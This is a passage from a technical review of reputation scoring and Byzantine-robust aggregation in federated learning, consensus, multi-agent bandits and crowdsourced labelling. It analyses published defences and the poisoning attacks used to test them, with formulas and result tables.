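The paper uses two windows for the sake of its proof. The short window ensures that the error keeps falling where the slope is steep, and the long one ensures that training moves on from saddle points, which are flat but not minima. A single window is enough to prove that training reaches a flat point, which takes a number of rounds proportional to $(\alpha^2+1/m)/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of the remaining gradient. The $\alpha^2$ term is again due to the attackers.

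Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested windows of one and six epochs on the same network, again with four dishonest workers in ten. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table gives test accuracy (%) under six attacks, using the best of three learning rates. The Krum runs had only three attackers, because four exceeds Krum's limit. Zeno, another defence, tests each update on ten examples and averages the six that do best.

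| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coordinated shift | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Wrong labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 |
| Reversed gradients × 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 |

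The benefit of a record is clearest against the small coordinated shift. The attackers moved the average by 0.3 standard deviations of the honest gradients, too little to stand out in any one round, and the four rules that keep no record collapsed. But after 100 rounds, the totals of any two honest workers were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while an honest and a dishonest total were at least 12.5 apart. SafeguardSGD removed all four attackers within 150 rounds.

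It also detected a worker that behaved honestly for half an epoch and then attacked. The worker's distance from the reference grew like $\sqrt{t}$ before the attack, as an honest worker's does, and in proportion to $t$ afterwards.

The weaker defences look even worse beside no defence at all. Under reversed gradients, plain averaging reached 81.4%, more than Krum or either median.

SafeguardSGD never caught the workers with wrong labels or old gradients, but those workers did no harm. The reversed gradients scaled by 0.6 are more worrying, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose that factor to stay just under the thresholds. The server caught none of these attackers, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar task with 100 classes, it fell from 68% to 60%. With a factor of 0.7, the server caught one, two and four of the attackers in three runs on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows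 the thresholds can therefore stay in for the whole run, but only by limiting the damage.

### Averaging scores

Many systems keep a record of scores instead of reports, usually as an exponential average. If $s_t$ is a reporter's score for round $t$ alone, its reputation $r_t$ changes by

$$r_{t+1}=\lambda r_t+(1-\lambda)s_t$$

where $\lambda$, the memory, is the share of the old reputation that survives each round. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, start everyone at 1 and set $\lambda=0.9$. Their round score measures how closely an update's direction matches the trimmed mean.

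A score reflects the size of an error but not its direction, so honest errors above and below the truth do not cancel when the coordinator averages scores. In the running example, honest reports are on average 0.02 away from the truth. A liar who is always 0.02 too high has the same average gap, however long the record. If the coordinator averaged the reports instead, the honest averages would approach the true value of 0.50, while the liar's would stay at 0.52.

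Exponential averages also respond slowly. Suppose a good round scores 1, a bad round scores 0, and the check recognises every bad round. With $\lambda=0.9$, a perfect reputation falls to $0.9^n$ after $n$ bad rounds in a row, so it takes 12 bad rounds to fall below 0.3 (0.31 after 11 rounds, 0.28 after 12).

A reporter who cheats every fifth round does much better. Each bad round multiplies its reputation by 0.9, and the four good rounds that follow close about a third of the remaining distance to 1. If $h$ is its reputation just before it cheats, the cycle repeats when

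$$h=1-0.9^4\,(1-0.9h)$$

which gives $h=0.84$. Its reputation therefore moves between 0.76 and 0.84 and never meets a cut-off of 0.5. Even a reporter who cheats every third round stays between 0.63 and 0.70. An attacker who prefers bursts can cheat six times in a row, stop at 0.53, and be back above 0.9 after 15 good rounds.

Changing the memory does not solve the problem.

| Memory $\lambda$ | Bad rounds in a row to fall below 0.3 | Reputation when cheating every fifth round |
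|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.48 to 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 120 | about 0.80 |

With a memory of 0.5, the occasional cheat's reputation dips below 0.5 for one round in five, but an honest reporter who fails two checks in a row falls to 0.25. With a long memory, a reputation settles near the share of good rounds, which is 0.8 for this cheat. Several of the filters that Bouchiha and Blanc tested wrongly flagged about a quarter of honest reports. An honest reporter flagged that often would average 0.75 and rank below the cheat.

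### Losing reputation faster than gaining it

The coordinator can make reputation fall quickly and recover slowly, but this is safe only if the filter rarely flags honest reporters. Suppose the memory is 0.5 after a bad round and 0.95 after a good one. The reporter who cheats every fifth round now settles between 0.16 and 0.31, below the cut-off of 0.5, and is excluded. But an honest reporter whom the filter wrongly flags in a random quarter of rounds averages 0.23 and is excluded too. If the filter flags it in only one round in 20, its average is 0.66.

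Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2023) put the harsher penalty into each round's score in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*. Their system trains a classifier to recognise web pages about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, so that a browser can warn people about trackers on those pages. Users label pages and send model updates. The server compares each number in an update with the corresponding numbers from all other users and replaces outliers with the median.

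If the server accepts $P$ of a user's numbers and rejects $N$, the score for the round is

$$R=\frac{\kappa P+Wa}{\kappa P+(1-\kappa)N+W}$$

with $\kappa$ below one half, so that a rejection counts for more than an acceptance. The formula comes from subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. $W$, normally 2, sets how much uncertainty remains when there is little evidence, and $a$ is the share of that uncertainty that counts in the user's favour. With $\kappa=0.3$ and $a=0.5$, for instance, a user with 10 rejections among 100 numbers scores 0.78, and one with 50 rejections scores 0.31.

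The reputation is an average of the most recent rounds' scores, with weights that decrease exponentially with age. Good and bad rounds lose weight at the same rate, so the extra penalty applies only within a round.

In simulations, a single attack with poisoned data lowered an attacker's reputation by at least 25%. When attackers continued, 80% of their scores ended below 0.5, about half an honest user's score. Those who attacked once and then again 50 to 80 rounds later lost reputation both times. Chu and colleagues credit this to the outlier check, which judges each round separately and ignores reputation. An attack that the check misses does not lower the attacker's reputation, whatever the attacker's record.

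Chu and colleagues also tested the system with real users, through a browser extension called EITR. The users labelled pages about Covid-19, a subject that an older classifier, trained on data from before the pandemic, recognised as health-related only 53% of the time. The new classifier learned the subject quickly, although the users' labels were noisy and inconsistent. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it is better evidence that the system tolerates careless users than that it resists attackers.

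### When a steady gap leads to exclusion

Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, worked out how large a steady gap must be before a record excludes its owner completely. Their reporters have no coordinator. Each one takes the median of its neighbours' values, position by position, and measures each neighbour's gap $l_t$ as the largest difference from that median in any position. It then updates that neighbour's record:

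$$L_t=\lambda L_{t-1}+l_t$$

Here a high record is bad. The reporter uses a function called sparsemax to convert the records into weights that add up to 1. Sparsemax gives a weight of exactly zero to neighbours whose records are much worse than the others', and a constant $\eta$ sets how strict this cutoff is.

A neighbour with a steady gap of $g$ builds up a record of $g/(1-\lambda)$, because the old gaps form a geometric series. The records of honest neighbours shrink to zero as the honest reporters come to agree. Sparsemax then gives zero weight to any neighbour whose record is above $1/(\eta d)$, where $d$ is the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest reporter has. Every dishonest neighbour therefore loses all its weight in finite time, and never regains it, if its gap stays at or above some $g$ with

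$$g>\frac{1-\lambda}{\eta d}$$

With $\eta=0.002$ and three honest neighbours, a reporter without memory detects only steady gaps above 167. Setting $\lambda=29/30$, which gives a memory of about 30 rounds, lowers this threshold to 5.6. A longer memory therefore makes smaller lies detectable, as long as the attacker keeps lying.

The result requires each honest reporter to have more honest neighbours than dishonest ones. It also assumes that the honest reporters come to agree, which the paper's convergence theorem cannot justify here. The theorem requires $\eta$ to be small. With $H$ honest reporters and no message larger than $M$, its limit on $\eta$ forces the threshold for $g$ above $2M(H-1)/\sqrt{d}$. This is at least $2M$, since $d$ is at most $H-1$, but no message can be further than $2M$ from the honest average. The limit on $\eta$ and the threshold for $g$ can therefore never both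 be met, and the evidence that reporters both agree and exclude the liars comes from experiments.

Huang and colleagues ran one of these on eight Raspberry Pi computers, a laptop and a desktop, connected by Wi-Fi. Two of the six dishonest devices sent random values. The other four sent each neighbour's own value back to it, which looks like perfect agreement, but added 100 to one position every tenth round.

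Only the new method reached agreement. The scheme of Ramos and colleagues failed partly because it keeps no record of past rounds, so each attacker appeared honest in nine rounds out of ten. WLA keeps a full record but compares neighbours with the reporter's own value, so the echoing attackers built up excellent records at the start and kept high weights for a long time.

The formula explains the success, although these attackers do not keep the steady gap the theorem requires. Once the honest reporters nearly agree, if an attacker's report is off by 100 every tenth round, its record moves between about 256 and 348, always above the limit of 167. Without memory, the record would be 100 in the attack round and near zero in the other nine, so it would never cross the limit.

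### Attackers who change machines

All these records rely on a dishonest reporter staying dishonest. But an attacker who breaks into machines can move from one to another, and a machine with a temporary fault recovers. A newly captured machine then has a clean record, while one that is honest again still has a bad record because of what an intruder did earlier.

Permanent removal works worst against an attacker that changes which machines it controls. Suppose an attacker controls eight of 17 machines and periodically picks a new eight at random. After five choices, the chance that it has never controlled a given machine is $(9/17)^5$, or about 4%. A server that removed every machine it caught would soon have few or no machines left.

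SafeguardSGD still performed well under the small coordinated shift when Allen-Zhu and colleagues let it readmit everyone at the end of each long window. But readmission gives every attacker a new allowance, much as returning under a new name would. Dorfman and colleagues object that attackers have no reason to switch machines only when a window ends. They compare how far back several methods look during a run of $T$ rounds. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors for every method except their own.

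| Method | Length of memory | In a run of a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine SGD | $T$ | 1,000,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | $T^{5/8}$ | 5,600 |
| Worker momentum | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Dorfman and colleagues | $\log T$ | 20 |

With worker momentum, each worker sends an exponential average of its own recent gradients, and the server applies a robust rule to those averages. An attack designed for this method can bias all the averages at once by changing which machines are dishonest in only about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ rounds.

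DynaBRO, the method of Dorfman and colleagues, carries no record of the workers from one round to the next. It gets a similar benefit from extra data within the round. In each round the server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each worker computes $2^J$ gradients. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' first gradients, to the averages of their first $2^{J-1}$ and to the averages of all $2^J$, which gives $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$. It then uses

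$$g=\hat g^0+2^J\big(\hat g^J-\hat g^{J-1}\big)$$

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so on average the differences add up to the estimate from the largest batch allowed, about $T$ gradients. The server's estimate therefore has the same bias as if every worker had computed about $T$ gradients, but each worker computes only about $\log_2 T$ on average.

Switches in which workers are dishonest do no harm between rounds, because the method carries nothing over from one round to the next. A switch while workers are still computing can spoil the estimate, so the server checks whether $\hat g^J$ and $\hat g^{J-1}$ differ by more than noise from honest workers would explain. If they do, it uses $\hat g^0$ alone. With this check, the method tolerates about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds with such switches before its guarantee weakens. The proof assumes that all workers draw on the same data.

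Dorfman and colleagues tested the method, without the check, on handwritten digits. Eight of the 17 workers were dishonest, with a new eight chosen at random at regular intervals. The method's accuracy hardly changed, whether the attackers changed every five rounds or never. Momentum of 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, but momentum of 0.9, which averages over about ten, still worked when they changed every 20.

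The results were less one-sided on CIFAR-10, where each of 25 workers turned dishonest at random for a fixed time. Momentum of 0.9 did slightly better than the new method when few workers were dishonest at once, but the new method did clearly better when more were, sometimes over half.

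## Weighting and excluding reporters by score

A score has no effect until the coordinator acts on it. In soft weighting, the coordinator multiplies each report $x_i$ by its sender's score $r_i$ and divides by the sum of the scores:

$$\bar x_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\sum_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

In hard exclusion, it drops every reporter whose score is below a cut-off $q$ and gives the others equal votes. If $A$ is the set of reporters with $r_i\ge q$, the result is

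$$\bar x_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}x_i$$

### What a wrong score costs

In the running example, let the score be $\max(0,\,1-\text{gap}/0.1)$, with the median of 0.515 as the consensus. The honest reporter at 0.46 has a gap of 0.055 and scores 0.45. Soft weighting gives it a little under half a vote, while hard exclusion with a cut-off of 0.5 removes it. Liars at 0.55 score 0.65, so each gets about two thirds of a vote under soft weighting and a full vote under hard exclusion. Soft weighting therefore makes a smaller mistake with both the honest reporter and the liars.

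Hard exclusion does better when the scores rank reporters correctly but penalize liars too little. Under the exponential formula with $k=10$, liars who report 0.80 still score 0.44. Soft weighting with those scores gives 0.548, so the liars shift the result about half as much as they would a plain average. Excluding reporters who score below 0.9 removes all three liars and gives 0.500.

The table returns to the first formula and compares the results for three different lies.

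| All three liars report | Plain mean | Median | Soft weighting | Hard exclusion, $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.590 | 0.515 | 0.504 | 0.507 |
| 0.55 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.521 |
| 0.565 | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.526 |

Weighting and excluding reporters by score both beat the median when the liars are at 0.80, but neither beats even the plain mean when they are at 0.55. Hard exclusion does worst because, like Xu and Klabjan's filter, it drops the honest reporter at 0.46 and keeps all three liars.

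The lie of 0.565 is the most damaging one under either rule. Suppose the other reports have a total weight of $W$ and a weighted mean of $m$. Adding a reporter with score $r$ and report $x$ moves the mean by

$$\frac{r\,(x-m)}{W+r}$$

If $m$ is close to the consensus, $x-m$ is roughly the reporter's gap $g$, so the numerator is roughly $g(1-g/0.1)$. This is zero when the reporter agrees with the consensus and when the gap is 0.1, where the score reaches zero. It peaks at 0.025, when the gap is 0.05. Under hard exclusion with $q=0.5$, the numerator is roughly $g$, which reaches about 0.05 just before the cut-off.

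So a score limits one reporter's influence on the result but does not eliminate it. Narrowing the band would reduce that influence, but it would also lower the scores of honest reporters. With a width of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the honest reporter at 0.46 would score zero.

An error of 0.017 in a single estimate may be tolerable, but in training such small pushes can add up from round to round.

### Lies inside the honest spread

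Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far attackers can shift their updates without standing out. The attackers compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate each parameter's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so they do not need to see anyone else's update. They all then send $\mu+z\sigma$ for every parameter, choosing $z$ so that a few honest workers lie even further out. Those honest workers and the attackers together form a majority, so the median is the attackers' value.

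With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two honest workers have to report values more extreme than the attackers', and the paper's formula gives $z=1.75$. This is slightly too high because the formula counts all 50 workers as honest. Only about one of the 26 honest workers would be that extreme, and the attackers would need $z\approx1.4$ to expect two. Even so, with a fifth of the workers corrupt, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50% and got past every defence that Baruch and colleagues tried.

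Scores based on distance are especially vulnerable to this attack. An honest update differs from the mean by about $\sigma$ in each of the model's $D$ parameters, so it lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean overall. An attacker who shifts every parameter by $z\sigma$ is $z\sigma\sqrt{D}$ away. With $z=0.5$, the attacker is half as far from the honest mean as a typical honest reporter and earns a better score. The attackers' errors are identical, so they don't cancel in the average as honest errors largely do. Late in training, when the average honest step is small compared with the noise, a shift of half a standard deviation can be enough to reverse that step.

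Later attackers searched for the largest lie that a given defence would accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020) treated this as an optimisation problem, and its attacks substantially raised the error rates of four supposedly robust methods. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the search more effective in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021). Their attacker averages the honest updates it knows, picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of that average, and shifts its false update from the average as far in that direction as the filter allows. An attacker that does not know the filter keeps its update close to the honest ones.

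On CIFAR-10, when attackers could not see other reporters' updates, the 2020 attack lowered accuracy by 11.8 points and the 2019 attack by 30.0. The new attack lowered it by 45.6 points when the attacker knew the filter and by 44.5 when the attacker did not, so keeping the filter secret gave almost no protection.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence that finds the single direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update extends along it, and removes a fixed share of the updates, starting with those that extend furthest. Attackers whose updates are close to the honest mean overall can still stand out in this direction, because their updates all deviate from it in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the worst loss of accuracy from 36.8 points to 6.1, even though the two researchers had designed an attack against it. The theory assumes that honest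 reporters draw on the same data. When data differed between reporters, the defence clearly improved accuracy only against attackers who could not see the honest updates.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, argue that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because the attackers coordinated only within each round. Their own attack keeps its updates consistent across rounds. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, show that distance-based filters can weaken as training progresses, because all updates shrink and false ones come to resemble honest ones. They tested Multi-Krum with a fifth of the reporters mislabelling one class of image as another, such as cats as dogs. Its protection collapsed after about 20 rounds, and over the next 30 rounds the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average.

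Che and colleagues address this by having each reporter also send the current model's error on its own data. This error should stay high for reporters training towards a poisoned goal. The method cut the success rate of backdoor attacks to less than half the rate with Krum. However, each reporter calculates its own error, so an attacker could send a falsely low number.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack that lowers accuracy by 8 to 10% more than earlier attacks, and concludes that existing defences should not be regarded as secure.

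### What reputation adds to a robust rule

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, combine soft weighting with a hard edge. The server measures each reporter's gap $g$ from the geometric median and turns it into a factor $\phi(g)$. The factor is 1 up to a lower threshold, falls in a straight line to 0 at an upper threshold, and stays there. A reputation $r_i$ averages past values of this factor, and the reporter's weight is

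$$w_i=r_i\,\phi(g_i)$$

A reporter with a perfect record therefore has no influence in a round where its gap exceeds the upper threshold.

Sheikhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise attacks in 5G network traffic, using ten reporters. Their method reached 98.7% accuracy. Bulyan, the best rule without reputation, reached 96.2%. It applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of the selected updates. The median reached 71.2% and the geometric median 53.3%. Their method reached 84.8% with only the gap and 78.5% with only the reputation, so each part contributed.

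These results probably come from crude attacks. Sheikhi and colleagues describe seven in ten reporters as malicious. If they had all agreed on one false update, the geometric median would have been close to it, and the method would have treated them as trustworthy. Bulyan also did well, although it is designed for fewer than a quarter of reporters being dishonest. The false updates were most likely scattered, which fits the attacks listed, such as random noise, reversed updates and large perturbations.

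Accuracy also depends on the choice of thresholds. With a lower threshold of 5, raising the upper one from 7 to 10 cut accuracy from 97.7% to 63.1%. With thresholds of 10 and 20, accuracy was 55.4%. Under the formula Sheikhi and colleagues use, higher thresholds let more false updates in, so these thresholds were too lenient, not too strict as they claim. They chose the settings from preliminary experiments, which a coordinator facing an unknown attack cannot do. They acknowledge that an attacker might also behave well first and attack later, as the attackers discussed in the previous section did.

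*FLAIR* (Sharma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) scores reporters by how much their updates reverse direction, rather than by distance. If training is going well, few parameters should suddenly reverse direction. The server computes a flip-score for each reporter by adding up the squared changes in all the parameters that move against the previous global update. An attacker opposing honest progress has a high flip-score. But if the previous update was itself poisoned, honest reporters have high flip-scores because their updates work against it, and attackers have low ones. The server therefore penalises the reporters with the highest and lowest flip-scores.

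If there are $m$ reporters and at most $c$ attackers, the server penalises the $c$ highest and $c$ lowest scorers each round. A penalised reporter loses $1-2c/m$ points, and everyone else gains $2c/m$. Each reporter's reputation $r_i$ keeps 99% of its old value each round, and the reporter's weight is proportional to $e^{r_i}$.

In practice, this soft weighting is close to hard exclusion. With 100 reporters and $c=20$, a penalty subtracts 0.6 points and a reward adds 0.4. After ten rounds, a reporter who was rewarded every time has about 14,000 times the weight of one who was always penalised. The exponential also magnifies differences due to chance. If the server catches all 20 attackers, it must still penalise 20 of the 80 honest reporters every round. If chance decides which ones, their reputations end up with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a 3-point difference changes a reporter's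 weight by a factor of 20. In the experiments, about a quarter of honest reporters had negligible weight even when nobody attacked.

The table gives test accuracy in percent when a fifth of the reporters are dishonest. The attacks come from the 2020 study and target either Krum or the trimmed mean.

| Rule | Digits, Krum attack | Photographs, Krum attack | Digits, trimmed-mean attack | Photographs, trimmed-mean attack |
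|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83 | 40 | 65 | 47 |
| The targeted rule | 9 | 10 | 36 | 55 |
| FLAIR | 88 | 61 | 91 | 68 |

FLAIR did much better than the rules without scores, though these attacks were designed against those rules. Without an attack, FLAIR matched plain averaging on the digits and scored four points lower on the photographs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows FLAIR's algorithm, the previous round's cut-offs and its own reputation weight. The attacker starts from the attack on the trimmed mean and restores 5% of the parameters at a time to their honest values, beginning with the least important, until its flip-score is below the cut-off. The other attackers then try to compensate for the weakened attack. FLAIR still reached 90% accuracy on the digits, compared with 92% without an attack. Plain averaging reached about 58% under the original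 attack. The attackers gave up much of their strength to avoid detection, and the cut-offs changed between rounds.

This is stronger evidence than a test against an attacker who does not know the defence. But Sharma and colleagues ran the version with reputation weights on only the digits, an easy task. That version adapts an older attack that targets each round separately, and it does not test an attacker who pushes gently in one direction throughout training.

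### A mimic with a steady drift

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, designed an attack of this kind to test their own system. In statistical mimicry, the attacker sends

$$\tilde g=(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha(\hat\mu+\epsilon)+\gamma d$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's own honest update, and $\hat\mu+\epsilon$ is a made-up update drawn from the attacker's estimate of how honest updates are distributed. The mixing share $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The last term is a push $\gamma$ in a fixed direction $d$ that is too small to stand out in any one round but adds up over many.

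FLARE's reputation $R_i$ combines three scores. One rises when an update points the same way as the reporter's own past updates, and another falls when the update is a statistical outlier. The third depends on how regularly the reporter takes part and how steady its response times are. The server shifts the balance between the three as training progresses. It excludes reporters below half of a moving threshold and weights the rest by reputation and by their number of training examples $n_i$:

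$$\text{change in the model}=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,n_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i R_i\,n_i}$$

The sums include only the reporters who were not excluded, and $\Delta_i$ is a reporter's update after clipping to limit its size. The experiments used 100 reporters, 20 of them dishonest, over 200 rounds. The table gives FLARE's accuracy in percent on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10.

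| Attack | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 91.7 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Random noise | 90.6 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9 | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| Honest in 70% of rounds | 92.5 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6 | 51.1 | 71.5 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 86.3 | 22.6 | 29.3 |

FLARE handles the first four attacks well. Mimicry cuts its accuracy on the house numbers to 51.1%, and the 2019 attack leaves a nearly useless model on two of the three tasks. The abstract's claim that FLARE maintains high accuracy under both attacks is true only for the digits.

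The three scores explain much of this. An attacker who always drifts the same way is consistent with its own past behavior, so the first score barely penalizes it. The second score penalizes outliers, which both attacks are designed to avoid looking like. An attacker who reports on time also does well on the third.

Younesi and colleagues report that FLARE had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy of eight methods under these two attacks. The rules without scores therefore did little or no better, and the 29.3% on CIFAR-10 seems to reflect a weakness shared by all eight methods. The paper's detection rates for the two attacks are nearly identical to its accuracy figures on all three datasets. One set was probably copied into the wrong table, so it is unclear how many of these attackers FLARE caught.

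Experiments by Younesi and colleagues support soft weighting. When they removed it and kept everything else, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 to 16 points, depending on the attack. On average, removing it did more damage than any other removal in their main comparison.

### Blocking in cooperative bandits

Reporters in a bandit problem can check another reporter's recommendation by trying the recommended arm, whereas a federated learning server usually cannot test a report this directly. Vial and colleagues used this ability to build a form of temporary exclusion called blocking, which needs no consensus and no honest majority.

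Their setting has $K$ arms, $n$ honest reporters and $m$ malicious ones. Each honest reporter permanently explores its own small share of the arms, about $K/n$, and keeps two extra places for arms that others recommend. The algorithm runs in phases that grow longer. After each phase, a reporter asks a random neighbour for the neighbour's best arm and replaces the worse of its two extras with it. The best arm spreads through the group, and each reporter has to explore only a few bad ones. A malicious reporter can spoil this by recommending one bad arm after another, each of which takes time to rule out.

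The 2020 rule blocks a neighbour if the arm it recommended is not the reporter's most played arm in the next phase. A bad recommendation at time $t$ leads to a block until about $t^2$. If the neighbour gives another bad recommendation as soon as the block ends, the next block lasts until about $t^4$. A neighbour who gives bad advice at pull 10 can therefore do so again at about pulls 100, 10,000 and 100 million. Honest reporters also make mistakes early on, when they have little data, but those blocks are short.

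When everyone can ask everyone, the rule reduces each honest reporter's regret over $T$ pulls to the order of

$$\Big(\frac{K}{n}+m\Big)\frac{\log T}{\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two best arms. For a reporter working alone, $K$ replaces the bracketed term. With 100 arms, 25 honest reporters and 10 malicious ones, the bracketed term is 14 instead of 100.

The rule can fail badly in a sparser network. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) gives an example in which the honest reporters form a line, and each can ask only the honest reporters next to it and one malicious reporter connected to them all. There is one excellent arm, some mediocre ones and some worthless ones. The right half of the line initially knows only worthless arms, so it has to learn about the excellent arm from the left half.

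1. For 255 phases, the malicious reporter recommends only arms that the listener already uses and will go on using most, so nobody blocks it.
2. In phase 256, it recommends a mediocre arm to the second reporter in the right half.
3. That reporter then asks its honest neighbour on the left, who still knows only worthless arms and recommends one.
4. The neighbour's arm does much worse than the mediocre one, so the reporter blocks its honest neighbour until phase 66,564.
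5. During the block, no better arm can get past that neighbour. When it ends, the malicious reporter plays the same trick one place further along the line.

Phase $j$ ends after $j^2$ pulls, so the first block lasts about 4.4 billion pulls. The next lasts until roughly phase 4.4 billion. The malicious reporter never has to recommend an arm that looks bad to the listener, so the rule punishes only honest reporters.

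The sequence depends on who happens to ask whom, and its probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the line. But the delay grows doubly exponentially, which more than offsets the small probability in expectation. The expected regret of the last reporter in the line is therefore of order at least $T/\log^7 T$ until $T$ reaches about $e^{e^{n/3}}$. This is nearly linear, so the reporter learns almost nothing useful in that time.

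In the example, reporters block an honest neighbour just after changing their choice of best arm. Vial and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A reporter blocks a neighbour only if the reporter has played the recommended arm very little and has not changed its choice of best arm for some time.

The second condition eventually stops honest reporters from blocking each other. If a reporter has preferred the same arm for long enough, its honest neighbours will have asked for its advice and heard about that arm. Any arm they now recommend must be nearly as good, so the reporter will play it often enough that it doesn't block them. The best arm can then spread along any connected network of honest reporters. In the regret formula, the number of malicious reporters among a reporter's own neighbours replaces $m$, so in the long run malicious reporters elsewhere in the network don't add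 to its regret. The delay before this happens is polynomial in the size of the problem instead of doubly exponential.

Vial and colleagues also ran simulations with 25 honest reporters, 10 malicious reporters and 100 arms, linking each pair of reporters with a fixed probability. When that probability was one quarter and the malicious reporters chose their recommendations cleverly, the old rule did worse than having every reporter work alone. The new rule beat both working alone and sharing without blocking at every link probability they tried, although they used less cautious settings than the theorem requires. The old rule had slightly lower regret than the new one only in the fully connected network, where the best arm spreads quickly anyway and the old rule keeps out more bad advice by blocking more readily.

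## Scoring crowd workers who answer only a few questions

Someone who buys labels from a crowd usually can't test them the way a reporter in a bandit problem can test a neighbour's advice, by pulling the recommended arm. The buyer has only a handful of other answers to compare each label with. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) used five sets of real labels in which each question had between three and ten answers on average. The average worker had answered between 30 and 75 questions, after the researchers removed anyone with fewer than three answers.

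When answers are labels, a worker's gap on one question is 0 if they match the consensus and 1 otherwise, so the average gap is a disagreement rate. The consensus is sometimes wrong, so careful workers can be penalized for correct answers. If every worker is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time and the majority of three 90%. The rate is also noisy when workers answer only a few questions. Even if the requester knew every true answer, a worker with 80% accuracy would get six or fewer out of ten right 12% of the time, and someone guessing at random would get seven or more right 17% of the time.

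### Estimating the answers and the workers together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patients' true responses. The method starts with a guess, then alternates between counting each observer's errors against the estimated true responses and using those error rates to work out the most likely responses.

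Let $e^w[k,c]$ be the probability that worker $w$ answers $k$ when the truth is $c$, and let $p[c]$ be the share of questions whose true answer is $c$. Let $q_j(c)$ be the current probability that the true answer to question $j$ is $c$.

1. Set $q_j(c)$ to the share of workers who answered $c$ on question $j$.
2. Re-estimate each worker's errors, counting every question in proportion to $q_j(c)$, and set $p[c]$ to the average of $q_j(c)$ over all questions:

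$$e^w[k,c]=\frac{\sum_{j:\,w\text{ answered }k} q_j(c)}{\sum_{j:\,w\text{ answered}} q_j(c)}$$

3. Re-estimate the answers, where $y_j^w$ is worker $w$'s answer to question $j$:

$$q_j(c)\;\propto\;p[c]\prod_w e^w[y_j^w,c]$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In this example, five workers answer the same six questions.

| Worker | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Matches with the majority |
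|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | 5 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | 5 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | 4 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 4 |
| E | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | 5 |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | |

A score based on agreement with the majority ranks A, B and E equally. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single accuracy for each worker instead of a full set of error rates, and assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Four of the five workers give each of A's first five answers, and two give the sixth, so A's first estimated accuracy is $(5\times0.8+0.4)/6=0.73$. Each answer is then weighted by its worker's odds of being right, which are 2.75 for A and B, 1.31 for C and D, and 2 for E. On question 6, the odds in favour of yes are $2.75^2/(1.31^2\times2)\approx2.2$, a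 probability of 0.69.

| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C and D | Accuracy of E | Probability that Q6 is yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.999 |

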